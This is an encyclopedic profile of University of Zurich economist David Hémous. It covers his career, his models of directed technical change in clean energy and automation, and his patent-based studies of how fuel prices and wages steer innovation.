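# David Hémous: growth economist at the University of Zurich

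## Training, posts and fields of research

David Hémous is a macroeconomist at the University of Zurich, where he holds the UBS Foundation Professorship of Economics of Innovation and Entrepreneurship. His interests are long-run growth, environmental economics and international trade. He studies why firms develop the technologies they do and how those choices affect wages, inequality and the climate. Most of his work starts from the premise that inventors respond to prices and wages, so a carbon tax or a minimum wage affects which machines firms invent as well as which they buy. He builds mathematical models on that premise and tests their assumptions on data from individual firms.

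### Education and academic posts

Hémous first studied physics, economics and engineering, and earned an engineering degree at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau, outside Paris, according to the UBS Center's *David Hémous* (December 2015). He received his doctorate in economics from Harvard University in 2012. When asked in 2015 why a bright student should choose economics, he cited its breadth, from monetary policy to markets for organs.

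His public biographies give neither the title of his thesis nor the names of his advisers. His entry in RePEc, a large database of economics papers, gives only the university and year of his doctorate. It also lists papers from 2009, three years before the doctorate, with Philippe Aghion, a theorist of growth through innovation, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, both of whom have since won the Nobel memorial prize. These papers do not establish who supervised him.

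From 2012 to 2015 he was an assistant professor of economics and political science at the business school INSEAD, where he taught macroeconomics to MBA students. He then joined the University of Zurich as an assistant professor. The UBS Center, an economics centre at the university, endowed the post to establish innovation as a research field in the economics department.

Hémous was still an assistant professor in August 2018. His biographies do not give the date of his promotion to associate professor, and the University of Zurich's notice of his promotion to full professor, *Promotion David Hémous*, is undated. He became a full professor after winning a prize in 2022, since the Harvard Environmental Economics Program's *David Hemous* mentions that prize but still lists him as an associate professor. He is not named among the 2025 promotions in the University of Zurich's *People*, or in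 the university's *Professorial Appointments 2026* (2026), which runs to late August. However, one entry in the 2026 list, between 26 January and 5 May, has no names, so he could have been promoted in early 2026 or before 2025.

The University of Zurich's *Endowed Professorships of the UZH* lists Hémous's post as a permanent full professorship with 13 million Swiss francs from the UBS Foundation of Economics in Society.

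Outside the department, Hémous has been affiliated since 2013 with the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based research network, and he is an affiliated professor at the UBS Center. In April 2024 he was a visiting scholar at MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu co-directs. The initiative's *Economic Policy Invited Policy Session* announced a joint online appearance by him and Acemoglu that month on the macroeconomics of AI, but gives no dates for the visit.

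### Basic concepts

Hémous uses endogenous growth models, in which technology improves because firms choose to invest in research. In some other growth models, the pace of technical progress is fixed in advance, so a carbon tax cuts emissions only by making people burn less fuel. In an endogenous growth model, the tax also gives carmakers a reason to work on batteries, which cuts emissions further in later years. Economists have often left this response out when calculating the best carbon tax, according to the UBS Center.

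Directed technical change is the idea that prices, wages, market size and existing knowledge determine which kinds of technology firms develop. Expensive petrol, for example, makes research on electric engines more attractive. Existing knowledge can have the opposite effect, because engineers who know a lot about combustion engines find those easier to improve. In the 2015 interview, Hémous said this is why an economy left to the market stays "locked-in with fossil fuel technologies".

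Economists measure the strength of such a response with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. Hémous gave an example of an elasticity of 1 in the same interview, when he said that he and his coauthors had estimated that a 10% increase in the gas price leads to a 10% increase in clean patents in the car industry, meaning patents for electric, hydrogen or hybrid engines.

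His research on wages distinguishes two kinds of innovation. Automation innovations let machines do tasks that workers did before, as when a welding robot takes over a job on an assembly line. Horizontal innovations are new products, which raise demand for workers of all skill levels. For example, a firm that launches the first electric bicycle has to hire both engineers and assembly workers. Not all new machines are automation innovations. *How labour conditions impact automation, and vice versa*, an article from the European Union's research database CORDIS, gives the example of an invention that reduces energy use instead of labor.

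Two ratios measure the effects on workers. The skill premium is the wage of high-skill workers relative to that of low-skill workers. If an engineer earns 60 francs an hour and a packer earns 40, the premium is 1.5. The labor share is the part of national or industry income that workers receive. In an industry that generates 100 million francs of income and pays 60 million in wages, it is 60%. The two can move separately, since a firm can pay workers a smaller share of its income without changing the skill premium.

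Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. A bakery that bakes 5% more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 5%.

### Coauthors and subjects

Hémous's own list of papers, the University of Zurich's *Research*, contains eleven journal articles. He wrote five with the economist Morten Olsen, another five with Aghion, and one alone. The articles with Olsen are mostly about automation, trade and relations between firms, and those with Aghion are mostly about climate and top incomes.

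Hémous and Olsen wrote *The Rise of the Machines*, which models automation and inequality, and a survey of directed technical change that covers both labor and the environment. They also worked with Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Carlo Zanella on patents and wages. A 2015 article with Adam Guren concerns how economies adjust to trade when workers' skills are specific to a sector. Another joint article, from 2018, is about long-term business relationships and, as its subtitle "Static Gains and Dynamic Inefficiencies" indicates, their immediate benefits and their costs over time. The UBS Center's 2015 notice had already listed the effect of outsourcing on firms' innovation strategies among Hémous's current projects.

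Hémous wrote his first climate paper with Acemoglu, Aghion and Leonardo Bursztyn. Their model of clean and dirty technologies first circulated in 2009 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2012. Hémous, Acemoglu and Aghion then wrote a version for rich and poor countries and later, with Lint Barrage, a paper on shale gas. Hémous's only solo article (2016) deals with environmental policies that a country adopts on its own. He wrote the study of car patents with Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Ralf Martin and John Van Reenen.

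Hémous studied top incomes with Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Antonin Bergeaud and Richard Blundell. They examined whether innovation helps to explain the growing share of income that goes to the richest 1%. The answer matters for policy because the case for intervention is stronger if that growth comes from inheritance or weak competition. Hémous also wrote about this work for general readers in an INSEAD Knowledge post titled "Innovation Enriches the 1%, While Increasing Social Mobility".

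Dechezleprêtre coauthored both the car paper, which is part of the climate research, and the automation paper. Both rely on patents. The European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists (EAERE) gave him its award for researchers under forty in 2020, and EAERE's *Antoine Dechezlepretre* singles out his work with patent data.

Hémous had an early interest in fiscal policy that he did not pursue further. In 2009 he, Aghion and Enisse Kharroubi circulated a paper on how government budgets over the business cycle affect the growth of industries, and on the role of limited access to credit. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published it in 2014. Also in 2009, he wrote a policy brief with Aghion and Reinhilde Veugelers for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Its title, "No green growth without innovation", would fit much of his later climate research.

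### The European grant and the prizes

In 2018 the EU's European Research Council (ERC) awarded Hémous a Starting Grant, which is for scientists in the early years after their doctorate. The grant was worth 1,295,890 euros over five years, according to the University of Zurich's *Four Million Euros Awarded to Three UZH Researchers* (2018). It funds project number 805007, with the short name AUTOMATION.

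Earlier studies had measured how automation affects incomes. Hémous also wanted to study how wages affect automation, and to quantify both effects. In an interview with Krenk (2019), he gave the example of a country raising its minimum wage. Low-paid workers gain at first, but firms then have more reason to buy machines that replace them, and machine makers have more reason to invent such machines. Hémous wanted to know whether this could cancel out the increase within a couple of years.

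The original plan, which CORDIS published, had three parts. Hémous would use patents to estimate how the wages a machine maker's customers pay affect its innovation in automation. He would then estimate the effect of automation on wages in local labor markets. Finally, he would fit an endogenous growth model to data on Danish firms and use it to work out the long-term effects of a higher minimum wage, lower labor costs or a tax on robots.

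CORDIS's *Automation and Income Distribution*, a progress report for May 2023 to April 2025, describes the patent study as complete, and the *Journal of Political Economy* has published that study. The local study now covers employment in the United States, although the plan referred to wages. Its statistical results were ready, but the team had not yet written the paper. For Denmark, the researchers had established the main facts about the labor share but had done only preliminary work on the model. The project has therefore measured how inventors react to labor costs, but as of April 2025 it still needed a finished model to assess the long-term effects of a robot tax.

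Hémous received the EAERE award for researchers under forty in 2022, two years after Dechezleprêtre. The association gives it each year to the economist under forty whose contribution to environmental economics it judges most significant. The prize is 1,000 euros in book vouchers, according to EAERE's *European Award for Researchers in Environmental Economics under the Age of Forty*. In 2023 *The Rise of the Machines* won the best paper award of the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The journal had published it in 2022, eight years after Hémous and Olsen first circulated it, so the model took shape well before the current wave of generative AI.

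### Working papers

Economists usually circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it. Hémous lists six such papers, and four are at an advanced stage of review at journals that economists rank among their top five. "Conditionally accepted" means that the editors will publish the paper after some final changes. "Revise and resubmit" means that they have invited a new version that responds to referees' criticism but haven't promised to publish it, so the findings may still change.

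| Working paper | Coauthors | Earliest version in RePEc | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Spillover Effects of Top Income Inequality | Joshua Gottlieb, Jeffrey Hicks, Morten Olsen | 2017 | Conditionally accepted, *Econometrica* |
| Advantageous Selection as a Policy Instrument | Steve Cicala, Morten Olsen | 2022 | Revise and resubmit, *American Economic Review* |
| Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition | Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Lint Barrage | 2019 | Revise and resubmit, *Review of Economic Studies* |
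| Trade, Innovation and Optimal Patent Protection | Simon Lepot, Ralph Ossa, Thomas Sampson, Julian Schärer | 2023 | Revise and resubmit, *American Economic Review* |
| The Firms behind the Labor-Share Decline | Morten Olsen | None | No journal named |
| Transition to Green Technology along the Supply Chain | Philippe Aghion, Lint Barrage, Eric Donald, Ernest Liu | 2024 | No journal named |

Several of these papers have changed over time. Cicala, Hémous and Olsen had "Adverse Selection" in their title in 2022, and a Zurich version from 2026 still does. The patent-protection paper had four authors in its 2023 versions, and Ossa, a Zurich colleague, is now the fifth. He was chief economist of the World Trade Organization from 2023 to 2025, according to the University of Zurich's *Ralph Ossa Nominated as Vice President*. The authors revised the paper as recently as July 2026.

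The paper on the labor share comes from the Danish part of the ERC project. The project's study of automation and American employment is not yet on Hémous's list of papers.

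## Models of what steers innovation

In *Green Innovation*, a 2024 lecture, Hémous cites DICE, the climate model of the economist William Nordhaus, as the standard example of a model that takes technical progress as given. In such a model, the most important policy question is often what the carbon price should be. Many studies of wages likewise took progress in computers and robots as given. Hémous dropped this assumption in two models, one of energy and one of wages.

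### Clean and dirty research

Hémous built the energy model with Acemoglu, Aghion and Bursztyn in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Firms use labor and machines to make a clean input and a dirty input, such as solar power and coal power, and use these inputs to make a single final good. Making the dirty input damages the environment. If environmental quality falls to zero, it never recovers, which Hémous and his coauthors call an environmental disaster.

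At the start of each period, every scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds improves one machine by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period. Scientists choose the sector with the higher expected profit. The ratio of clean to dirty profit is:

(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. η is the chance of success, p is the price of the input, L is the labor used to produce it, and A is the quality of its machines in the previous period. α measures how much production relies on machines.

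A sector with better machines attracts scientists because each invention improves those machines by a percentage of their current quality. A sector with more workers also offers a larger market for new machines. Prices instead draw research toward the backward sector, which can charge more because it produces less.

The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input raises the use of clean relative to dirty input by about 3%. Once prices and employment have adjusted, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research depends mainly on (A_c / A_d) raised to the power (1−α)(ε−1). For example, if clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and α is one third (the paper's value), clean research is only about 40% as profitable as dirty research when ε is 3,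 but about 26% more profitable when ε is 0.5.

When clean and dirty inputs are substitutes and fossil technology starts far enough ahead, all research goes into dirty machines. That widens the gap and makes dirty research even more attractive, which economists call path dependence. Without government intervention, dirty production grows without limit and causes an environmental disaster.

### How substitutability decides the outcome

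The model has three possible outcomes. With α at one third, the line between weak and strong substitutes is at an elasticity of 1.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research without policy | What can prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (complements) | Clean until it catches up, then both | An end to long-run growth |
| Between 1 and 1.5 (weak substitutes) | Dirty only | Permanent intervention |
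| 1.5 or more (strong substitutes) | Dirty only | A temporary subsidy for clean research, if the environment starts in good enough condition |

If clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, the government has to pay scientists to do clean research, but only until clean machines are far enough ahead of dirty ones. After that, scientists stay because clean research is more profitable. Workers also move to the clean sector, and dirty production stops growing.

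When clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, the same subsidy redirects research but does not stop the growth of dirty production. As clean output expands, the dirty input becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so firms make more of it even though the machines that produce it have stopped improving. When the inputs are complements, the economy cannot grow without more of the dirty one.

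Acemoglu and colleagues consider strong substitution the realistic case, because clean energy can do the same jobs as fossil energy once firms can store and transport it. They did not estimate the elasticity of substitution, but used values of 3 and 10 in a numerical example, with a discount rate of either 0.1% or 1.5% a year. The discount rate measures how much less weight people give future welfare than present welfare.

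In three of the four combinations, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately. In the fourth, with an elasticity of 3 and the higher discount rate, the switch comes only after about 50 years. Temperatures then rise for about 300 years and peak close to the disaster level, which is 6°C of warming in the model. The optimistic result therefore depends heavily on an assumed number.

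Delay lowers welfare because dirty technology keeps improving, which leaves clean technology further behind. With an elasticity of 10 and the lower discount rate, waiting ten years lowers welfare as much as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

### Why the authors add research subsidies to a carbon tax

A carbon tax makes firms pay for the damage they cause now and discourages research into dirty technologies. Hémous and his coauthors still recommend a separate subsidy for clean research, because inventors do not earn the full value of their inventions. Someone who improves a solar panel this year profits from this year's sales, but not from the work of engineers who build on the improvement for decades afterward.

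In *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (2021), a review of the field, Hémous and Olsen explain that most of the benefit from a better coal plant comes today, while much of the benefit from a better solar panel comes later if the economy is going to move to clean energy. Inventors who look mainly at near-term profit will therefore do too little clean research even when the carbon tax is right. Longer patents would not fully solve the problem, because later inventors would still build on earlier work.

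A government could use the carbon tax alone to redirect research, but the tax would have to be much higher. In the numerical example with an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the initial tax is 40 times as high without the subsidy as with it. Such a tax cuts production and consumption more than the pollution itself warrants.

The case for subsidies is weaker for inventions that save energy, such as more efficient engines. Energy and other inputs are complements, so research tends to flow to whichever technology is behind. The economists John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson modeled this case and concluded that subsidies may not be necessary. Hémous and Olsen accept that a carbon price can provide most of the incentive needed for energy-saving inventions, but not for developing alternatives to fossil fuels.

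They also point out a limitation of the 2012 model, which fixes the number of scientists, so every additional researcher in clean technology means one fewer in dirty technology. In practice, a subsidy might also draw people from other work, which would change its cost.

In his 2016 solo article, Hémous modeled trade between two countries, only one of which has a climate policy. Its carbon tax pushes energy-intensive production to the other country, where the larger market encourages more dirty innovation, and global emissions can rise as a result. Research subsidies at home, possibly with a tariff on carbon-intensive imports, can reduce emissions in both countries.

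### Shale gas

*Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) applies the energy model to the American shale gas boom and examines how the boom affects research. Many people regard gas as a bridge to renewable energy because it emits less than half as much carbon dioxide as coal per unit of electricity.

In the short run, cheap gas leads power companies to burn gas instead of coal, which reduces emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5% in the main estimate. It also makes electricity cheaper, so people use 8% more of it. On net, emissions fall by about 4.5%.

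The long-run effect works through innovation. Cheap gas enlarges the market for fossil-fuel power plants, so more scientists work on improving them and fewer on renewables. In the model, the boom starts to raise emissions from American electricity in 2023, and by 2100 they are about 30–35% higher than without it.

The outcome also depends on policy. If support for clean energy stays at its 2006–2020 level, the boom pushes the United States into what the authors call a fossil-fuel trap, in which research moves permanently towards fossil fuels. Without the boom, research would have moved to clean energy. If the large clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act are permanent, the country escapes the trap, but the boom still delays its transition to clean energy.

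In the model, the best response to the gas boom is mainly a larger subsidy for green research. The best subsidy is about 70% even without the boom, and the boom adds another 25 percentage points in the early decades but hardly changes the best carbon tax. With both policies in place, cheap gas would have raised welfare.

The model gives a ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents of 1.52 before the boom and 1.08 after it, close to the actual 1.47 and 1.02. The authors did not use this ratio to set the model's parameters, so the match supports the innovation part of the model. But they acknowledge that other factors may have contributed to the fall in the ratio, including Chinese solar production and a shortage of easy remaining inventions. The forecast for 2100 also depends on the elasticity of substitution, for which they use a published estimate of 1.86, well below the values of 3 and 10 in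 the 2012 example.

### Automation and new products

Hémous and Olsen apply similar reasoning to wages in *The Rise of the Machines*. Firms in their model use low-skill and high-skill workers to make many different products. Horizontal innovation adds new products, which at first only people can make. A firm can later hire high-skill workers to automate a product, and machines then do some of the low-skill tasks. The share of automated products rises when firms automate and falls when new products are added.

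The incentive to automate comes from low-skill wages. As a hypothetical example, suppose a machine can do an hour's task for $12.

| Hourly wage | Cost with the machine | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $12 | None |
| $15 | $12 | $3 |
| $20 | $12 | $8 |

When the wage rises by a third, from $15 to $20, the saving from using the machine rises by 167%. The reward for inventing the machine therefore grows faster than the wage. In the full model, machines only partly replace workers, so firms still employ some people on automated tasks.

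Hémous and Olsen (2014), in the first version of *The Rise of the Machines*, describe three phases of development:

1. Low-skill wages are low, so firms automate little. Inequality and the labor share are constant.
2. Low-skill wages have risen enough to make automation worthwhile. It then slows their growth, or even reverses it, and the labor share falls.
3. The share of automated products stabilizes. Low-skill wages grow, but more slowly than high-skill wages.

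In the second phase, automation affects low-skill wages in two opposite ways. It lowers them by replacing workers in some tasks, and raises them by making the economy more productive, which increases demand for the work that people still do. When automation is rare, the productivity effect is larger and low-skill wages rise. At higher levels of automation, the replacement effect is larger and further automation lowers those wages.

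High-skill workers gain in either case, because machines do not replace them and more production needs their skills. The skill premium therefore rises even when low-skill wages grow. The labor share falls because firms spend on machines part of what they used to pay workers.

Automation eventually levels off because the reward for automating grows more slowly relative to its cost. In the example above, the saving is 20% of a $15 wage and 40% of a $20 wage, but it can never exceed 100% of the wage. The high-skill workers who do the automating also become more expensive. New products keep arriving unautomated, and in the end they offset the products that firms automate.

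The 2014 version also includes middle-skill workers. In that version, inequality first rises across the whole range of wages. Wages then polarize, as middle-skill workers lose ground to both high-skill and low-skill workers.

### What the calibration can and cannot prove

To calibrate a model, economists choose its parameters so that its results resemble real data. According to the 2022 version of *The Rise of the Machines*, the calibrated model reproduces the paths of the American skill premium, labor share and labor productivity. In their 2021 review, Hémous and Olsen give the period as 1963 to 2012 and also list automation. The 2014 version also covered the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers, which the model could explain because it let people adjust how much they worked in response to wages.

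The fit shows that rising wages and the resulting automation could have produced these trends, but it does not prove that they did, because a different model could fit the same data. In the review, Hémous and Olsen discuss at length a serious rival model by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's rival model, firms also choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones, but the economy can reach a balanced growth path, on which wages grow as fast as output and the labor share is constant. Too much automation makes labor cheaper relative to machines, so inventors turn back to new tasks. A long fall in the labor share must therefore have a cause outside the model. They suggest tax advantages for equipment, a popular focus on automation and weaker government support for research. Hémous and Olsen instead explain the fall as a normal stage in the growth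 of a rich economy.

The disagreement stems from different assumptions about how new products affect productivity. If they raise the productivity of workers but not of the machines that later replace them, low-skill and high-skill wages can grow at the same rate in the long run. If they raise both, low-skill wages must grow more slowly. The three American series do not show which assumption is right. Hémous and Olsen leave open how much of the rise in automation came from normal development and how much from shocks or policy.

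In a 2018 discussion of *The Rise of the Machines*, Ofer Setty of Tel Aviv University argued that the model's predictions are clear only for the third phase. He found the second phase consistent with the American data, but noted that low-skill wages can rise or fall during it and that the result for the labor share depends on assumptions about technology. The third phase could be far in the future, since its timing depends on how quickly additional automation research becomes less productive.

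Setty also doubted that the third phase would come. In the model, automation levels off partly because it requires expensive high-skill workers. If machines could do the automating, this limit would disappear and the second phase might continue until no low-skill jobs were left. He also asked what would happen if artificial intelligence replaced high-skill workers, which the model assumes cannot happen. This is a strong objection, because the prediction of a rising skill premium depends on that assumption. Hémous and Olsen acknowledge part of the problem in their 2021 review, writing that growth would become explosive if machines could take over any of the tasks involved in developing new products.

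### Whether policy has different long-run effects

Other accounts of the skill premium take the direction of technology as given. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain the premium as a race between the supply of educated workers and a steady trend in technology that favors them. Setty noted that their account has no role for machines that replace workers, and so cannot explain falling low-skill wages. Krusell and colleagues attribute the rising premium to equipment that makes skilled workers more productive. Setty asked why, in that approach, innovation had turned towards automation.

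Acemoglu argued in 1998 that more college graduates create a larger market for machines they can use. In Hémous and Olsen's model, the incentive to automate comes instead from the wages of low-skill workers. Market size plays no such role because automation and new products serve the same market.

According to the UBS Center, whether automation responds to incentives matters for policy because it changes the long-term effects of an intervention. Acemoglu and colleagues tested the same idea for energy in the 2012 climate paper by changing their model so that scientists went to the clean and dirty sectors at random, regardless of profits. When clean and dirty inputs were strong substitutes, disaster came later, because some scientists worked on clean technology even without a subsidy. But a temporary subsidy could no longer prevent it, and the government needed a carbon tax that kept rising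 forever.

The difference can also be moderate. The economist Stephie Fried, whose work Hémous and Olsen review, calculated that the carbon tax needed to cut American emissions by 30% in 20 years was 19.2% lower when innovation responded to the tax than when it did not. If clean and dirty inputs are complements, a temporary research subsidy does not change the long-run direction of research, even though scientists respond to profits.

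The evidence is thinner for automation. In Hémous's minimum-wage example, the long-run effect differs from the one in a model with fixed technology because inventors respond. Automation patents increase with low-skill wages, which supports the idea that inventors respond. But this response can also undo a policy. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a temporary burst of automation lowers wages relative to the cost of machines, and inventors then go back to creating new tasks until the economy returns to its old path.

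Hémous and Olsen see a strong case for green innovation policy, but they leave open whether governments should encourage or hinder automation. They also criticize their own field for neglecting how innovation policy affects income distribution.

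## What patent and income data show

Hémous and Olsen's model of automation assumes that firms automate more when low-skill wages rise. In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues tested this on the companies that invent the machines. They estimated that a machine maker files 2–5% more automation patents when the low-skill wages its customers pay rise by 1%. The 2025 version in the *Journal of Political Economy* gives the same range.

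Earlier researchers had mostly studied when firms buy labor-saving machines, not when they invent them. Purchases of a machine level off once every firm has it, but an invention gives other inventors something to build on, so its effects can grow over time.

### How keywords identify automation patents

Patent offices assign technology codes to every patent, but no group of codes covers automation in machinery, so Hémous and his coauthors had to work out which codes to count as automation. They searched only machinery patents, which make up about 18% of all patents and include those for machine tools and textile machines.

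Hémous and his coauthors searched the English text of 267,997 machinery applications at the European Patent Office for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". Some terms needed extra conditions. Because "automatic" also appears in phrases such as "automatic transmission", it counted only if it came up at least five times, or at least twice in a sentence with a word such as "welding" or "warehouse".

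Hémous and his co-authors calculated the share of patents under each technology code, or combination of codes, that contained at least one keyword. If the share was above 48%, the cut-off for the top 5% of codes, they treated every patent with that code as an automation patent. For example, if 60 of the 100 patents under a code mention robots, all 100 count as automation patents, including the 40 that do not.

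This method misclassifies some individual patents, but it can classify patents whose text is unavailable. Of roughly 549,000 machinery inventions from 1997 to 2011 with applications in at least two patent offices, only about 82,000 had a European application with an English description.

Hémous and colleagues define automation fairly strictly. They classified 9.4% of machinery patents as automation, while Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann, who trained an algorithm on patents they had labeled by hand, classified 29.8% of the same patents that way. Mann and Püttmann counted any device that works without human intervention, even if it does not take over a worker's existing task, so they included many elevators and printing machines.

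To check their classification, Hémous and his coauthors matched patents to the American industries that use the machines. Between 1980 and 1998, routine tasks declined faster in industries where automation patents made up a higher share of machinery patents. In manufacturing, a one-percentage-point higher share of automation patents was associated with a 1.3-percentage-point fall in the labor share per decade. These are only correlations, but they are what one would expect if the patents cover machines that replace workers.

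### Estimating the wages that customers pay

Many of the inventors are equipment makers that sell to factories around the world. The largest in the sample is Siemens. These firms' incentive to invent labor-saving machines depends on wages at their customers' factories. The researchers had no data on individual customers, so they used each firm's past patents to estimate where it sold its machines.

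A patent protects an invention only in the countries where the firm obtains it, and each application costs money. Firms therefore tend to apply where they expect to sell. For each firm, Hémous and his coauthors calculated the share of its machinery patents from 1971 to 1994 that covered each country. They gave larger economies more weight, but less than in proportion to their size, because large markets also attract more competitors. The average wage that firm i's customers pay in year t is then:

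w(i,t) = Σ κ(i,c) × w(c,t)

Here w(c,t) is the wage in country c, κ(i,c) is that country's weight for the firm, and Σ sums over all 41 countries. Each firm's weights sum to 1 and stay fixed, so the average changes only when wages do. The wage data cover hourly labor costs in manufacturing from 1995 to 2009. Low-skill workers are those without a high-school diploma, and high-skill workers have at least a college degree.

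For example, suppose half of a firm's customers are in Germany and half are in the United States, and low-skill wages in the two countries are equal. If German low-skill wages rise by 10%, the average low-skill wage across the firm's markets rises by 5%. With an elasticity of 2.97, one of the study's main estimates, and everything else unchanged, the firm files about 16% more automation patents (1.05 to the power 2.97 is about 1.16). A competitor with only a tenth of its customers in Germany would face a 1% rise in its average and file about 3% more. The study relies on such differences between firms.

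Past patents are an imperfect guide to sales, but Federica Coelli, Andreas Moxnes and Karen Ulltveit-Moe found that similar weights closely matched the actual sales of about 15,000 European firms.

### How inventors respond to wages

The main sample contains 3,236 firms that filed at least one automation patent between 1997 and 2011. They account for 53.5% of the world's automation inventions in machinery with patent applications in at least two countries. The median firm filed two automation patents over the period, while firms in the top 1% each filed about 194 or more.

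The researchers compared patents with wages from two years earlier to allow time for research. They ran the estimates with several sets of controls, first using wages in all countries and then using only wages outside the firm's home country.

| Effect of a 1% rise in | Automation patents | Other machinery patents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill wages, all countries | +2.2% to +3.6% | +0.3% to +1.7% |
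| Low-skill wages, foreign only | +4.2% to +5.3% | +1.1% to +1.7% |
| High-skill wages, all countries | −1.6% to −2.8% | −0.7% to +0.3% |
| High-skill wages, foreign only | −2.9% to −4.5% | −0.6% to −1.5% |

Higher wages for skilled workers reduce automation because factories need these workers to program and maintain the machines. One sentence in the 2024 manuscript describes this effect as positive, but all nine of the main estimates are negative. Low-skill wages have an effect of similar size in the opposite direction, so automation depends largely on the skill premium, the ratio of high-skill to low-skill wages. If all wages rise by the same percentage, the two effects roughly cancel out.

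Other machinery patents, such as those for machines that use less energy, respond much less to low-skill wages. Only one of the nine estimates of this effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Hémous and colleagues conclude that these inventions do not respond to wages, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest response. In a more direct test, they held the number of a firm's other machinery patents constant. The effect of low-skill wages on automation patents hardly changed, so higher wages do not simply make firms invent more of everything.

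Firms with access to more automation knowledge from other inventors also filed more automation patents. An initial response can therefore grow, as one firm's inventions help others.

### Whether wages are the cause

Wages and automation could rise together for other reasons. For instance, a German tax reform might raise German wages and also encourage German firms to do more research. The researchers therefore compared firms from the same home country in the same year, which removes anything that affects all of them equally and leaves the differences in their foreign markets.

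A boom in foreign manufacturing could still raise both wages and demand for robots. But the effect of low-skill wages remained when the researchers controlled for the size of the manufacturing sector in customers' countries, its mix of industries and recent inventions there.

They also ran two falsification tests, repeating each 4,000 times. In the first, they randomly assigned countries each other's economic histories, so that Germany might get Canada's wages. If the original result came from a flaw in the method, these false wages should often have produced effects just as large. In eight of nine cases, however, the probability of an estimate as extreme as the real one was below 10%, and for foreign wages it was below 1%. In the second test, they swapped market weights between firms from the same country, so that Siemens might get Bosch's. The real estimates were again extreme compared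 with the false ones. Wages three or more years in the future did not predict patents either, though they might have if exposed firms had already been on a different path.

These tests make a causal effect likely but cannot exclude every alternative. Something other than wages could explain the result if it increased demand for automation, but not for other machines, in countries where low-skill wages were rising. The authors consider this unlikely and turn to policy changes for more direct evidence.

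### Minimum wages and the Hartz reforms

The researchers repeated the analysis with minimum wages, using data from 22 countries. A 1% higher minimum wage was associated with 1.8–2.2% more automation patents. For foreign minimum wages alone, the estimates ranged from 1.4% to 2.6%, and the lowest was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Weaker results are unsurprising because most low-skill manufacturing workers earn more than the minimum.

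The other test used Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003–2005, which deregulated temporary work, cut long-term unemployment benefits and lowered social contributions on low-paid jobs. Low-skill labor costs in Germany then stagnated while high-skill costs kept rising. If the theory is right, firms that sold to Germany should have become less interested in automation. The researchers left out German firms because the reforms could have affected them in other ways.

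Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents grew 27.1% less at a foreign firm with a German weight of 0.1, close to the average, than at a firm with no exposure to Germany. Before the reforms, automation had been growing faster than other machinery inventions at the more exposed firms, but this trend reversed after 2005. The gap began to close after 2010, either because the effect was temporary or because of the Great Recession.

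Hémous and colleagues consider the 27.1% consistent with their wage estimates, which they say imply a decline of 30.8%. However, that calculation seems to assume that all of a firm's customers are in Germany. For a firm with a weight of 0.1 on Germany, the same method gives a decline of about 3%. The Hartz results therefore support the direction of the effect but not its size.

### How far the results apply

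Rough calculations from other research give elasticities of a similar order. Hémous and his coauthors derived 3.6 from Ethan Lewis's work on immigration and the adoption of automation in American factories. From Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of aging populations, they derived 3.9 for the adoption of robots and 1.5 for innovation. They advise caution because these figures depend on many assumptions.

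Hémous and his coauthors simulated a permanent 10% fall in the skill premium worldwide, starting in 1995, to show what their estimates could mean for the economy. The fall raised the share of automation in machinery patents by an average of 4.3 percentage points between 1997 and 2011, about as much as the actual increase. More than half of the effect came from firms building on each other's knowledge. They warn that readers "must not interpret the results of this simulation as predictive", because more automation would itself change the skill premium, which the simulation ignores.

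The patent study does not answer Hémous's question about whether automation could cancel out a minimum-wage increase, because it measures how inventors respond to wages but not how much their inventions later reduce wages or employment. It also covers only machinery and only wages before 2010. It leaves open whether rising high-skill wages have encouraged AI that replaces skilled workers.

### Fuel prices and clean cars

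Hémous had already used past patents to locate firms' markets in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), which compared car-industry firms whose markets had different fuel prices. When fuel became more expensive, firms filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Hémous and his colleagues estimated that the elasticities of patenting with respect to fuel prices were between 0.5 and 3 in size, which includes the figure of 1 he gave in his 2015 interview. They also checked that the patent weights matched the sales of major carmakers.

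The results support the energy model's assumption that prices redirect research. But unlike the automation study, the car study did not compare firms from the same home country in the same year. So if a government raised fuel taxes and funded battery research at the same time, the estimated effect of fuel prices could include some of the effect of the funding. Patents also do not show how many clean cars people bought or how far emissions fell.

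### Innovation and the top 1%

The research on top incomes concerns the amount of innovation instead of its direction. In *Innovation and top income inequality*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2019) found that the richest 1% receive a larger share of income in American states with more innovation. They attribute this to the temporary lead an invention gives a firm over its rivals, which lets the firm charge higher prices and increases its owners' income. An invention by a newcomer can also displace an established owner, which increases social mobility.

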